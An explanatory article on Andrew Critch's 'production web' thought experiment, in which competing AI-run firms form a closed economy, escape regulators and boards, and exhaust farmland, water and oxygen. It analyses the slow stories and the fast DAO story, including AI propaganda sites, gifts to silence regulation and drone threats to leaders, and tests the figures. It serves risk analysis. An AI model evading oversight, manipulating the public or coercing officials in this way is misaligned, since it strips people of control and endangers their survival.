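# The production web: fully automated companies that trade among themselves

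## What is the production web scenario, and who proposed it?

The production web scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast, about where the automation of business could lead. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on the risks of AI, set it out in March 2021. In the scenario, companies hand their management and engineering to AI systems, and those that hold back fall behind because they work more slowly and charge more. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. Together they cover raw materials, real estate, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so their network, the "production web", can operate without input from other companies and, before long, without human workers. Its goods are cheap and plentiful for years, but regulators can no longer follow its dealings and company boards can no longer redirect it. It eventually exhausts farmland,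 drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not. Nobody intends this outcome, and no single AI system or company causes it.

### One company and its AI

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with an example from *Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the human race, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a very big yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars and drives her child to soccer practice. Alexander then has the company replace the inventor with a program that evolves battery designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with business-running software. Each replacement makes sense as a way to increase profit. The result is a fully automated firm, meaning one where AI systems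 and robots do the work and make the management decisions, regardless of who owns it.

The software serving as chief executive still acts on behalf of the board and, through it, the shareholders. The board is its *principal*. Economists use the same word for the owners who hire a human executive, and they worry that the executive may pursue personal interests instead of the owners'. An AI system is *aligned* when it tries to do what its principal wants. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so a system can serve its board well in most decisions and a little badly in the rest.

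Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe alignment as the problem of ensuring that a system behaves in accordance with the values of some other entity, which might be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system aligned with one of these can act against the values of another. Software that faithfully follows the battery company's board may still pollute a river if the board does not mind, because it was never meant to act for the town downstream.

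The company could use AI in two ways. It could give a program a specification for a battery and a week of computing time, take the resulting design, and switch the program off. A system like this, which performs a defined task within set limits of time, resources and scope, is a bounded service. Or the company could tell a system to make it prosper and leave the means open. The system might then renegotiate contracts, buy a mine, commission new software or lobby a ministry, year after year, and the job would never be finished. A system that pursues a lasting goal in the world by whatever means it finds is an *open-ended agent*.

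Critch and Russell (2023) observe in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, that most research papers on such risks had focused on the misalignment of one advanced system, such as an agent whose goal is slightly wrong. The production web scenario instead involves many companies and many AI systems, most of them doing roughly what somebody asked.

### Many powers, at two speeds

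Writers on the future of AI call a world with one dominant power, whether a state, a company or an AI system, *unipolar* and a world with several *multipolar*. They also distinguish slow from fast "take-offs", meaning the period in which AI transforms the world. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, combined these two distinctions in a table to define his subject. The version below has the stories filled in.

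| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Outside the post | Production web, versions 1a, 1b and 1c |
| **Fast** | Outside the post | Production web, version 1d; "flash wars" between automated arsenals |

In the slow versions, existing companies automate over years, while in the fast one, newly released trading software builds its own economy in about twelve months. Critch asks readers not to dwell on the difference. He takes no position on exactly how fast such a scenario could unfold, but he expects that at any speed, several independent actors would be trading or fighting with one another.

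Critch's stories describe disasters in a world with many powers (the right-hand column), even though rivals can hold each other back. In these stories, competition discourages caution, because a company that stops to consult its board loses business to one that does not. He even suggests that factories that build more factories might be more likely to appear in a multipolar world than in a unipolar one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on the same distinction, suggests that multipolar scenarios nevertheless tend to be safer.

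### Critch's post and its purpose

Critch published the post on 31 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. He was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked full-time from 2017 to 2021, according to the Foresight Institute's page on him. His LessWrong profile lists a Berkeley doctorate in mathematics and past work as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street. Thomas Krendl Gilbert contributed interdisciplinary feedback and input on the central concept.

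In November 2020, Critch published a long survey of AI research areas in which he stressed the value of work on situations with many AI systems and many interested parties, but he gave no concrete account of how such a situation could end in human extinction. His 2021 post supplies several. In its opening lines, he states that he aims to describe how AI could bring about human extinction although "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause."

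Critch attributes the outcome to a process rather than a culprit. He calls it a robust agent-agnostic process, a social process that reaches the same result whichever actors carry out its parts. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler soon hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the person at the front may change several times without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that if you want to keep one member away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade that person alone.

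Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, put the idea in terms of markets. He wrote that it makes more sense to explain this kind of failure by the market's structure, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, than by what particular firms may or may not do.

The restaurant example is more benign than the economy because the walkers all want dinner, whereas companies in the production web need not share any goal. They keep pace because those that slow down lose out to competitors. Critch says this competitive pressure to produce is the process at work in his slow stories.

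Critch describes the same ending in two ways. In one, the combined behaviour of many agents destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant part but none primarily responsible. In the other, competitive pressure produced processes that gradually excluded people, first from control and then from existence. Critch regards the two descriptions as compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe a human body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against marginalising humanity, and the second suggests lowering the pressure itself and changing the rules under which companies deal with each other. He wants both, and worries that aligning or shutting down individual AI systems or companies would not be enough. He believes there are ways to lower the pressure, but says he is describing the problem before he has convincing solutions.

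Two years later Critch and Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, retold the story in a classification of harms by who is accountable for them. They put the production web in the first of six categories, "diffusion of responsibility", which covers harm from technology that no unified group created. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real instance, in which trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted and knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems with different owners can together do what no owner intended, but it provides little evidence about the later part of the scenario, where stepping in no longer works.

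Critch and Russell use analogies for that later part. An algal bloom lives on sunlight and seawater, needs nothing from people, and sometimes poisons swimmers, which shows that a self-sustaining system can be harmful without any intention behind it. The fossil fuel industry is an example of something people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. There is no precedent for companies that have stopped needing human customers.

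### Earlier versions of the idea

The oldest predecessor Critch names is Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", published in the magazine *Galaxy* in November 1955. According to the SF Encyclopedia, it is the most notable of Dick's several stories about fully automated factories. During a world war, an institute sets up a planet-wide network of automatic factories to supply the population. Five years later the war is over and the survivors want their industry back, but they cannot get the network to stop. It is designed to end production once people outside the network produce the same goods, but it owns all the equipment, so they cannot produce anything and the condition is never met. Meanwhile its search teams strip the land of minerals. Critch mentions the story because it resembles his fast version of the scenario. The endings are similar, but a single institute designs Dick's network in response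 to an emergency, and market competition plays no part in its creation.

Alexander adds competition to the scenario. He extends the battery company example until an algorithm-controlled fund owns the company and its batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. He then imagines a whole economy like this, in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that make goods for other algorithm-run companies. He calls this an "ascended economy". He thinks a loop with no people in it would form only by accident, and he does not expect this future, because a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an entire economy around it.

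The closest forerunner is Critch's own, a passage on the economic displacement of humans in his 2020 report with Krueger. It begins with the familiar worry that machines will take people's jobs, and follows it further than economists usually do. In their scenario, autonomous corporations outcompete human institutions. Idealists may have launched some of them, hoping to make finance or supply chains more transparent or efficient. Others move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials. If some combination of these corporations can sustain and expand an economy without people, people have nothing left to trade and lose their leverage over what they do.

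The report's argument for extinction also depends on the premise that human survival is fragile. People can live only within a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, whereas machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. A machine economy large enough to transform the planet and too strong for people to stop would therefore endanger them by default, through the resources it consumed or the waste it produced, unless the leading corporations coordinated to protect them. Since no single body would have decided to create that economy, Critch and Krueger expect that coordinated safety measures might be badly lacking.

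Most of the parts were in place by 2020. Earlier writers had described the forces that keep such a process going. Critch says he wanted to add in 2021 that the roles are interchangeable, meaning that it hardly matters which company or system performs which step, so he tells the story several times with the details changed.

None of these authors presents the production web as a prediction. Critch and Krueger write that their scenarios concern what might happen and ought to be avoided, and the 2023 version is labeled fiction. Critch does claim that at least a few processes of this kind could threaten human existence as AI improves. Whether the production web is one of them depends on things we can't learn from a story, including how firms behave without human customers, what governments do, and how well AI systems can run a company.

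### Why bounded services are a natural test

One well-known proposal for making advanced AI safer is to avoid building open-ended agents. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described a model called comprehensive AI services, in which general AI capability comes from many services that each perform a defined task. If the danger comes from a powerful system that pursues a lasting goal of its own, this model avoids that danger.

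The production web seems to need no such system. One service could set the battery company's prices, another could draft its contracts and a third could design its next factory. Each could stop when its task was done while the company kept expanding. A reader who reviewed Critch's post on LessWrong valued it for this reason, writing of AI risk that "It is not about agency", and added that Drexler's work already contained the insight. Another reader replied that most of the problem is about agency, and that the post draws attention away from it.

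That disagreement can be narrowed to whether companies built entirely from bounded services would still trade in a closed loop and slip out of human direction. A character in "Autofac" explains that each factory is confined to its own area of operation, "but the network itself is unbounded." If such companies would still escape human direction, limits on individual systems would not reduce this danger. If the scenario depends at some point on a system that keeps pursuing profit on its own initiative, removing that system should prevent the outcome.

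## How does the slow version go, step by step?

Following the decisions one at a time shows whether the scenario ever depends on a system that pursues profit on its own initiative. Critch tells story 1a as a continuous narrative in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, but it can be divided into eight steps, some of which overlap. In most of them, someone makes a choice that is reasonable given what everyone else is doing.

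### Step 1: Firms hand management and engineering to AI

Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and several competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software. The software analyses a company's cash flows, workflows, communications and staff relationships, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers then discover that the software can direct their staff without them, even when two employees quarrel. They choose to let it do so, and some companies automate the chief executive's job too. A manager at the battery company who already accepts nearly every recommendation would hardly seem reckless for no longer checking them.

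In 1a, engineering is automated later, after automated firms have begun trading with one another. One of these firms develops an "engineer assistant" that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant.

### Step 2: Firms that automate less fall behind

The more automated companies deliver sooner, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively. Customers buy from them because they are quicker and cheaper, and boards elsewhere respond to the lost orders by automating too. In the 2023 retelling by Critch and Russell, some companies keep human workers on principle but soon can't match their competitors' prices. Almost every company eventually automates fully or closes. Even a director who dislikes automation can then vote for it, because the workers would also lose their jobs if the company failed.

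*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

### Step 3: Automated firms trade mainly with each other

A small economy grows up among mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new generation of "precision manufacturing" companies then joins them. Their robots can build almost anything, given raw materials, a site, some 3D printers to start with, and electricity. The other companies supply these, and the manufacturers can build the machines that the other companies use. The supply chain becomes a closed loop, in which the companies supply all of one another's inputs.

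Critch and Russell separate two pressures. The first is to work faster inside the company, which drives the first two steps. The second is to finish deals faster by choosing trading partners that are also fully automated. If one supplier's software agrees terms in seconds and another supplier's sales manager replies on Monday, a company has a good commercial reason to choose the first supplier, even if nobody wants people out of the market.

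### Step 4: They no longer need outside input or human workers

Within a few years, most companies in the web replace all their human workers with software and robots that work faster and cost less. The workers receive very generous retirement packages. In the 2023 version, the payments are sometimes enough for a full retirement, and average quality of life improves in almost every country.

The packages remove a likely source of resistance. An employee who can retire comfortably has little reason to strike, and the company can afford to be generous because it will save on wages for years. Each departure also leaves one fewer person who knows how the company works and could refuse an instruction. The web still sells to the public at this stage, but it could now run without buying anything from outside companies.

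### Step 5: Regulators can no longer follow their dealings

The companies now make deals so quickly that waiting for banks run by people slows them down, so they switch to purely digital currencies. To anyone responsible for a company's finances, this is just a faster way to pay. Governments, however, lose the paper trail that ordinary money leaves. They can see how much the companies produce and how little it costs, but they can no longer learn much from an audit about how the companies do it.

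The currency is the least convincing detail in this step, because some digital currencies keep a public record of every payment. Even with a complete record, regulators could struggle to understand millions of deals that machines negotiated with one another. Critch's story 1c leaves out the currency and has the same result.

### Step 6: People can no longer redirect or stop them

The companies still have boards, but the directors are overwhelmed and can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Critch adds that cheap goods make harm difficult or impossible to prove in court, because American courts use the *consumer welfare standard* as a guide in antitrust cases.

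Antitrust law restricts monopolies, mergers and agreements between competitors. Under the consumer welfare standard, its only purpose is to secure the economic benefits of competition, such as low prices and high output, not to limit private power or protect small businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) notes that people disagree about the term's exact meaning, but that such other goals have little influence on how courts decide cases today. Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026), in *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard*, explain how the standard can help a company that has shut out its rivals and reduced competition. The company might still win by showing that its conduct raised output and lowered prices, whereas it would lose under the alternative they discuss, which protects competition itself. Companies in the production web could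 truthfully make this defense for years.

But Critch overstates the point. Antitrust is only one branch of law, and a farmer whose well has run dry does not need to show that prices have risen. Low prices are not always a defence in antitrust either. Glick and colleagues point out that courts condemn price-fixing between competitors even when it benefits consumers. Switching to a standard that protects competition might not help much, because competition among the companies in the web drives the early steps. Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, suggested that preventing such market failures might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies.

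By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. Critch doesn't explain how the defences got there, but companies routinely protect their factories against theft and sabotage. Critch and Russell compare the dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the tree. The best ending they can imagine is a coordinated shutdown followed by decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. So in any given year, a government that puts off the shutdown avoids certain hardship but accepts a danger that people may still dispute.

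### Step 7: Their output serves people less

Once people can't stop the companies, the companies no longer need to keep them content, and less and less of what the companies do benefits anyone. The software now makes the choices, such as sending steel to another factory when it could have been used for houses. Critch loosely describes the software's goal as "maximizing production", although its true objectives are opaque and come from training on business practices that once worked well. People disagree about whether software loyal to its owners would behave like this.

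The change could be hard to notice, and a minister who looked only at growth figures would see no reason to intervene. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a later account of how people might lose influence to AI, describes an economy that appears to thrive. Output grows, technology advances, and people may remain wealthy in absolute terms. Eventually, though, almost all economic activity could go towards AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure.

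### Step 8: Resources people need run out

Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run down until people can no longer survive. Each new plant takes some land and water, and the software that approves it can meet its production goals without leaving enough for people. Critch gives no quantities or dates, so this step is more an assertion than an estimate. In Critch and Russell's more open-ended version, people might shut the web down, fight it, or die before they can organise a defence.

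### What stories 1b and 1c change

Critch then tells the story twice more with some of the roles reassigned.

| | 1a | 1b | 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI first replaces** | Managers | Engineers | Managers |
| **Payments go through** | Digital currencies | Digital currencies | Automated banks |
| **Governments** | Lose the paper trail | Lose the paper trail | Demand reports, then loosen their rules |
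| **Ending** | People die out | People die out | People die out |

In 1b the events of step 1 happen in reverse order, and everything from step 2 onwards is the same. The first product is a coding assistant, which replaces engineers at every level and sometimes the chief technology officer. Companies still have to negotiate with customers and suppliers, so some use the assistant to create software that negotiates for them. Management is automated last, when a company in the web builds a tool that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software.

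Story 1c changes steps 5 and 6. The banks can't keep up with the flow of transactions, so some automate, and the companies take their business to those banks. Governments do more than in 1a, requiring the companies to report regularly on what they spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance, though this assumption is open to challenge. When citizens ask governments to shut the companies down, governments find they could do so only through civil war with the companies and the people who depend on them.

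### Competitive pressure as a control loop

These substitutions don't change the outcome, just as a change of leader on the walk to the restaurant doesn't change the destination. This is what Critch means by a robust agent-agnostic process.

Critch proposes that a robust process probably has a control loop behind it. A control loop detects a departure from some course and corrects it, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. In the production web, a company departs from the course when it works more slowly than its competitors. It then loses orders and must speed up or close. Critch argues that this pressure keeps the world "on track" towards faster and more powerful production, and removes slower ways of producing, including people. He wonders whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust", and it fits the thermostat better, since the room cools before it warms up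 again.

If he is right, one doesn't need to know which jobs will go first to predict that companies will replace people, or to act on the pressure that leads them to do so.

### How strong is the evidence for the loop?

The three stories illustrate what it would mean for the process to be robust, but they don't show that it is, because Critch chose the same ending for all of them. In 1b, Critch even replaces part of the text with a note that the details are the same as before. Supporting the claim would take evidence that could have turned out otherwise, such as a model with explicit assumptions or data on companies that automated less than their competitors.

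Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas provide a model of the first two steps. A number of identical firms, N, each choose what share of their workers to replace with AI. Replacing a worker saves the firm an amount s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the whole industry's products by an amount ℓ, because the worker now has less money. All the firms share that loss equally, so the firm that made the cut bears only ℓ/N of it. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. The most profitable share for a single firm to automate is

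(s − ℓ/N) / k

whereas firms that wanted the highest combined profit would count the whole loss and choose

(s − ℓ) / k.

Suppose, as in one of the paper's illustrations, that AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income. Then s is 0.7 of a wage and ℓ is 0.35 of a wage. With k equal to one wage, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks, which is also the best level for all firms together. Two competitors automate about 53% each, seven automate 65%, and the share approaches 70% as the number of firms grows. Competing firms would each earn more if they all stopped at 35%, but each one gains by automating more than that, regardless of what the others do.

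This supports part of Critch's claim. The firms are interchangeable, the result doesn't depend on any one of them, and the problem grows with the number of competitors. But the basic model contains no control loop. The firms choose once, and although a firm that holds back earns less, nothing later forces it to catch up or close. An extension in which AI also produces more than the workers it replaces comes closer to Critch's account, because a firm that automates ahead of its rivals takes sales from them. If the replaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead of too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, since workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

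Studies of real companies give the loop some support. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a survey of research on how organisations use AI, lists several. In one, Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson found that American firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly by developing new products, with the growth concentrated among larger firms. Another, of European and American firms from 2019 to 2024, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, again mostly at large firms. But a third found that older American establishments lost money before they gained, so competition may at first favour the companies that waited.

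A LessWrong reviewer of Critch's post had a related doubt. The stories assume that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Adoption figures support this doubt so far. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that the share of these large American companies that have adopted AI has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Outside the technology sector, adoption has been slow but is speeding up. Most of the companies evidently did not have to adopt AI in those years to survive. Much of this evidence concerns older and weaker AI, so the pressure to adopt it could still become much stronger.

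The pressure that companies report also differs somewhat from the one Critch describes. Staff interviewed for *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) spoke of stress when competitors showed off their AI projects, and one called competition "rather a push", as opposed to companies looking for good uses themselves. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy BCG of 640 chief executives and 2,360 other business leaders, which found that only 6% of companies planned to cut back their investment if AI failed to deliver in 2026. Companies that would keep spending without results are responding at least partly to one another's behaviour and to hopes of later returns. These motives could take them through step 1 as surely as a real cost advantage would, but they could also fade.

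Better evidence would come from cases where something outside the market, such as a national law or a strike, stops some companies from automating while their competitors carry on. If the loop is strong, those companies should lose business to competitors, and the survivors should return to automating as soon as they can. If they keep their customers for years, the loop is weak. The pressure to automate should also be greater in industries with many competitors than in protected ones. Testing step 3 would require purchasing records, rather than growth figures for companies that use AI, to show whether automated buyers favour automated suppliers even when price and quality are equal.

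### Changing the agents and easing the pressure

Critch proposes two remedies. One is to give each agent a strong enough preference against pushing people aside, and the other is to ease the competitive pressure through more cooperative rules. He admits that nobody has yet worked out how much pressure would be tolerable in any particular industry, or what the companies and people involved would have to see before they accepted new rules.

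He treats the second remedy as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested parties produce a desired result. For example, the automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose would charge each firm for the sales its competitors lose when it automates. In the example with seven firms, a tax of 30% of a wage on every automated task would reduce automation from 65% to 35%. A voluntary agreement would not hold in their model, because each member would gain by breaking it.

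Their model also shows why changing one company at a time might achieve little. A single firm that held back would give up its savings while the others carried on. However, the model assumes that all firms maximise profit, so it can't show what would happen if every firm's AI cared about keeping people in the economy.

Critch does not think every robust process is harmful. He endorses a 2019 proposal by Clark and Hadfield for a market in which regulators compete to offer solutions to AI risks, so that oversight could keep pace with the technology. Critch and Russell want at least one institution to monitor "the algorithmic economy" as a whole. It would regularly assess whether people could still shut that economy down or redirect it, and watch for closed loops as they form.

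## How does the fast version differ from the slow one?

Story 1d in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with new companies that have no managers to replace, while the slow stories automate existing ones. Critch calls these new companies decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. A DAO is run by software rules. It holds its money in a digital currency and spends it through "smart contracts", programs that make a payment once certain conditions are met. If the battery company were a DAO, a smart contract could pay the lithium supplier when a shipment reached port, without anyone approving the invoice.

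Members of real DAOs usually vote on the larger decisions. In Critch's DAOs, AI software does the bargaining and planning, so each one is a fully automated firm from the day it launches.

### What happens in story 1d

On day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a currency, GasCoin, and wants people to trade in it so that its value rises. It therefore publishes free bargaining software that developers can use to set up DAOs. Each DAO searches the web for companies that could profit from working together, introduces them by email and takes a cut in GasCoin. Developers have launched five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

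A DAO that bargains better earns more, so most DAOs soon buy computing power from human-run companies and experiment with new methods. By day 90, many can predict how companies and the stock market will behave and infer information that companies have kept private. One DAO sets up anonymous news sites, and by day 100 such sites are publishing true stories about particular companies, chosen to shift those companies' positions and make them more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. Other DAOs notice that the news sites work and start their own.

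The DAOs then move into physical production. Within six months, they make deals with mining, construction and robotics companies, and work has begun on large, well-defended facilities and the machines to run them. In the second half of the year, a DAO that grew rich on the stock market buys control of many major real estate companies. It builds solar-powered homes and gives them away, along with food from robotic farms. House prices fall, so many homeowners receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to stop them pressing for regulation. Some officials worry, but governments react more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem to be doing good.

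Early in the second year, a news site announces that a DAO has persuaded every nuclear-armed state to give up its nuclear weapons. The public celebrates. Some of the leaders agreed after lethal drones visited them. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and agree to divide the planet into three sectors to avoid conflict. By the time people understand the danger, they can't stop the factories, and the story ends the same way as the slow ones.

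### Do the numbers add up?

Critch's first housing figures add up. His project hires 100,000 carpenters in teams of ten, and with help from robots each team finishes a house in six hours. The 10,000 teams can therefore build 10,000 houses a day in one six-hour shift. But his estimate of the workforce looks wrong. He says 100,000 is almost a tenth of the world's carpenters, which would mean about one carpenter for every 8,000 people. If there are many more than that, hiring would be easier than he supposes.

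In the next, more demanding stage, robots replace the carpenters, and by the end of month 12 the project is building 100,000 houses a day. At ten workers per house, that would take a million robots on one shift, or 250,000 working around the clock. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire output of these gears, they could build roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. Making 250,000 robots would therefore be a huge jump from 2025, but one that the current output of reducers could supply.

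Building materials are a bigger obstacle. According to Critch, 10,000 houses a day roughly matches the world's previous rate of urban construction. Building ten times as many would take about ten times as much timber, concrete and glass. Suppliers would have at most six months to increase production, so they would have to double output about every eight weeks.

The self-copying factories are even harder to believe. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so it must work on more than one at a time. If one factory becomes six after a day, and each of those becomes six the next day, the number doubles about every nine hours. Critch doesn't say how big a factory is, but if each covered one hectare, one factory and its copies would fill the Earth's 15 billion hectares of land in about 13 days.

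This part of the story takes months, so the stated rate is too fast for Critch's own timeline. The spread would slow because each factory in the story shuts down once its resources run out, and because a factory surrounded by others has no room for a copy.

### How fast could factories really reproduce?

Robot production today grows much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026) counted five million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Denain and Rivière find that annual production of robotic arms has been doubling about every eight years. Production of humanoids has doubled every six months, but from a tiny base, and buyers mostly want them for research or marketing.

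A surge in demand could speed this up. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling. Denain and Rivière estimate from this and similar cases that production of established types of robot, such as arms and drones, could double every 10 to 16 months. New factories would still take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million.

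Those estimates assume that people run the factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work and all output went into making more machines, factories and materials. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With the production methods of 2017, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy can't grow like this because there would be no workers for the extra factories.

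Binder also published a longer series on the question. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes that the automated economy can drop things only human workers need, such as offices, use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. With these assumptions, its central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* considers only energy production and allows for decades of engineering progress. Its shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

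One hectare has to double about 34 times to cover all the land on Earth. The table shows how long that would take at each rate. The example is only for comparing speeds, since a real economy would not start from one hectare.

| What is growing | Doubling time | From one hectare to all land |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in story 1d | 9 hours | 13 days |
| Energy production, with advanced technology | 10 days to a month | 11 months to 3 years |
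| Whole economy, with the best known methods | 4 to 8 months | 11 to 23 years |
| Whole economy, with 2017 methods | About a year | About 34 years |

Critch's factories therefore reproduce at least 25 times faster than Binder's most advanced energy system. By Binder's figures, they couldn't keep this up on solar power. His advanced solar panel is a thin plastic film, made to last only a year, that robots unroll across the ground. At a sunny site, one hectare of film would supply about 35 gigajoules a day, but making that hectare takes about 41 gigajoules. A factory covered in this film couldn't make enough each day to cover one copy of itself. Critch's factories make five complete copies a day, and the film for those would take about six times the energy available. Even if manufacturing reached the thermodynamic minimum, the film would take nearly twice the energy available.

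According to Binder, fossil fuels and nuclear power have similar limits. He estimates that any of the three kinds of power system would take days to weeks, at best, to produce as much energy as it took to build.

Delays matter as much as energy. Suppose each factory starts k new ones a day, and each new one takes τ days to complete. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* uses a simple model of this kind, in which the number of factories grows at a daily rate g that satisfies

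g = k × e^(−gτ)

and doubles every 0.69/g days. With k = 5 and a delay of six hours, as in Critch's story, the doubling time is about six and a half hours. This is shorter than nine hours because new factories start copying themselves at once instead of waiting for the next day. If each factory had to wait a week for its parts, about as long as it takes to refine copper by electrolysis, the number would double in just under two days. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, and with that delay it would take 23 days. Making each factory more productive would help surprisingly little. At a delay of 168 days, factories that started ten copies a day instead of five would still need about 20 days to double.

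AI could shorten many of these delays by removing paperwork and building around the clock. But concrete and furnace linings need time to harden, and a new chip plant needs a period of adjustment before most of its chips work.

Critch compares his factories to gray goo, a hypothetical swarm of self-copying microscopic machines, which he considers an even faster variant. Binder can't rule out that machines could double their energy production in several days if they did everything on the spot, without moving power or materials. Only living things are known to grow as fast as Critch's factories. The quickest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or hold up a large structure. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) objected to treating biology as an upper limit, since nobody would expect a cheetah's speed to limit a robot's. The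 objection is fair, but the limits on energy and materials apply whether or not evolution ever reached them.

The main limit on growth changes as the economy expands. At first, there aren't enough factories, machine tools or parts such as reducers. Today's economy mostly produces consumer goods and services, so it first has to build the industries that make machines. Energy then becomes the main constraint. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder finds that energy production couldn't double within two years of full automation and would probably take about four years to do so. The second doubling would take roughly half as long. As growth speeds up, construction and transport delays matter more. Minerals are less of a problem at first, although the solar design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of the world's power supply. Binder concedes that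 chips and robots, which need long supply chains, could limit growth more than energy does.

All of Binder's figures depend on AI that can do essentially any human job. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Even on Binder's assumptions, story 1d could move fast only while it mostly involved software. Developers can copy a DAO in seconds, so no physical limit prevents dozens from appearing in two months or making deals with most large companies in five. The mines, power stations and robot factories would then take years to build, and during that time the DAOs would still depend on human-run power companies and suppliers, which could refuse to serve them. A more realistic version would begin like 1d and continue more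 like the slow stories, giving people much more time to notice what was happening.

### The two versions compared

| | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | Existing companies as they automate | New DAOs, automated from the start |
| **How people are won over** | Cheap goods and generous retirement packages | Free homes and food, gifts, favourable news |
| **Time to respond** | Years | About six months before construction starts, and about a year before threats |
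| **Open coercion** | None described, though facilities are well defended | Lethal drones visit heads of state |
| **Steps 1 and 2: firms automate, others fall behind** | Boards automate under competitive pressure | Merged into the release of the software |
| **Steps 3 and 4: trade among themselves, then independence** | Takes years | Shortened to about a year |
| **Step 5: regulators lose track** | Follows automation | Merged into the start, as DAOs use GasCoin from day 1 |
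| **Step 6: people lose control** | Dependence builds up gradually | Shortened by gifts, propaganda and threats |
| **Step 7: output serves people less** | Gradual decline | Shortened to months, after a year of free goods |
| **Step 8: resources run out** | People die out | Unchanged |

Step 2 changes more than the table suggests. In the slow version, a company that doesn't automate loses customers and may close. In 1d, existing companies and their customers profit from working with DAOs, so hardly anyone has a reason to object. The important competition is among the DAOs, each of which tries to bargain better than the rest and copies whatever has worked for others.

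Step 5 is also less complete than in the slow version. Most people don't notice how much business passes through DAOs, but well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers do. Governments know enough to worry, but they lack public support for acting, especially once some religious leaders have declared the DAOs a miracle.

### Does the speed matter?

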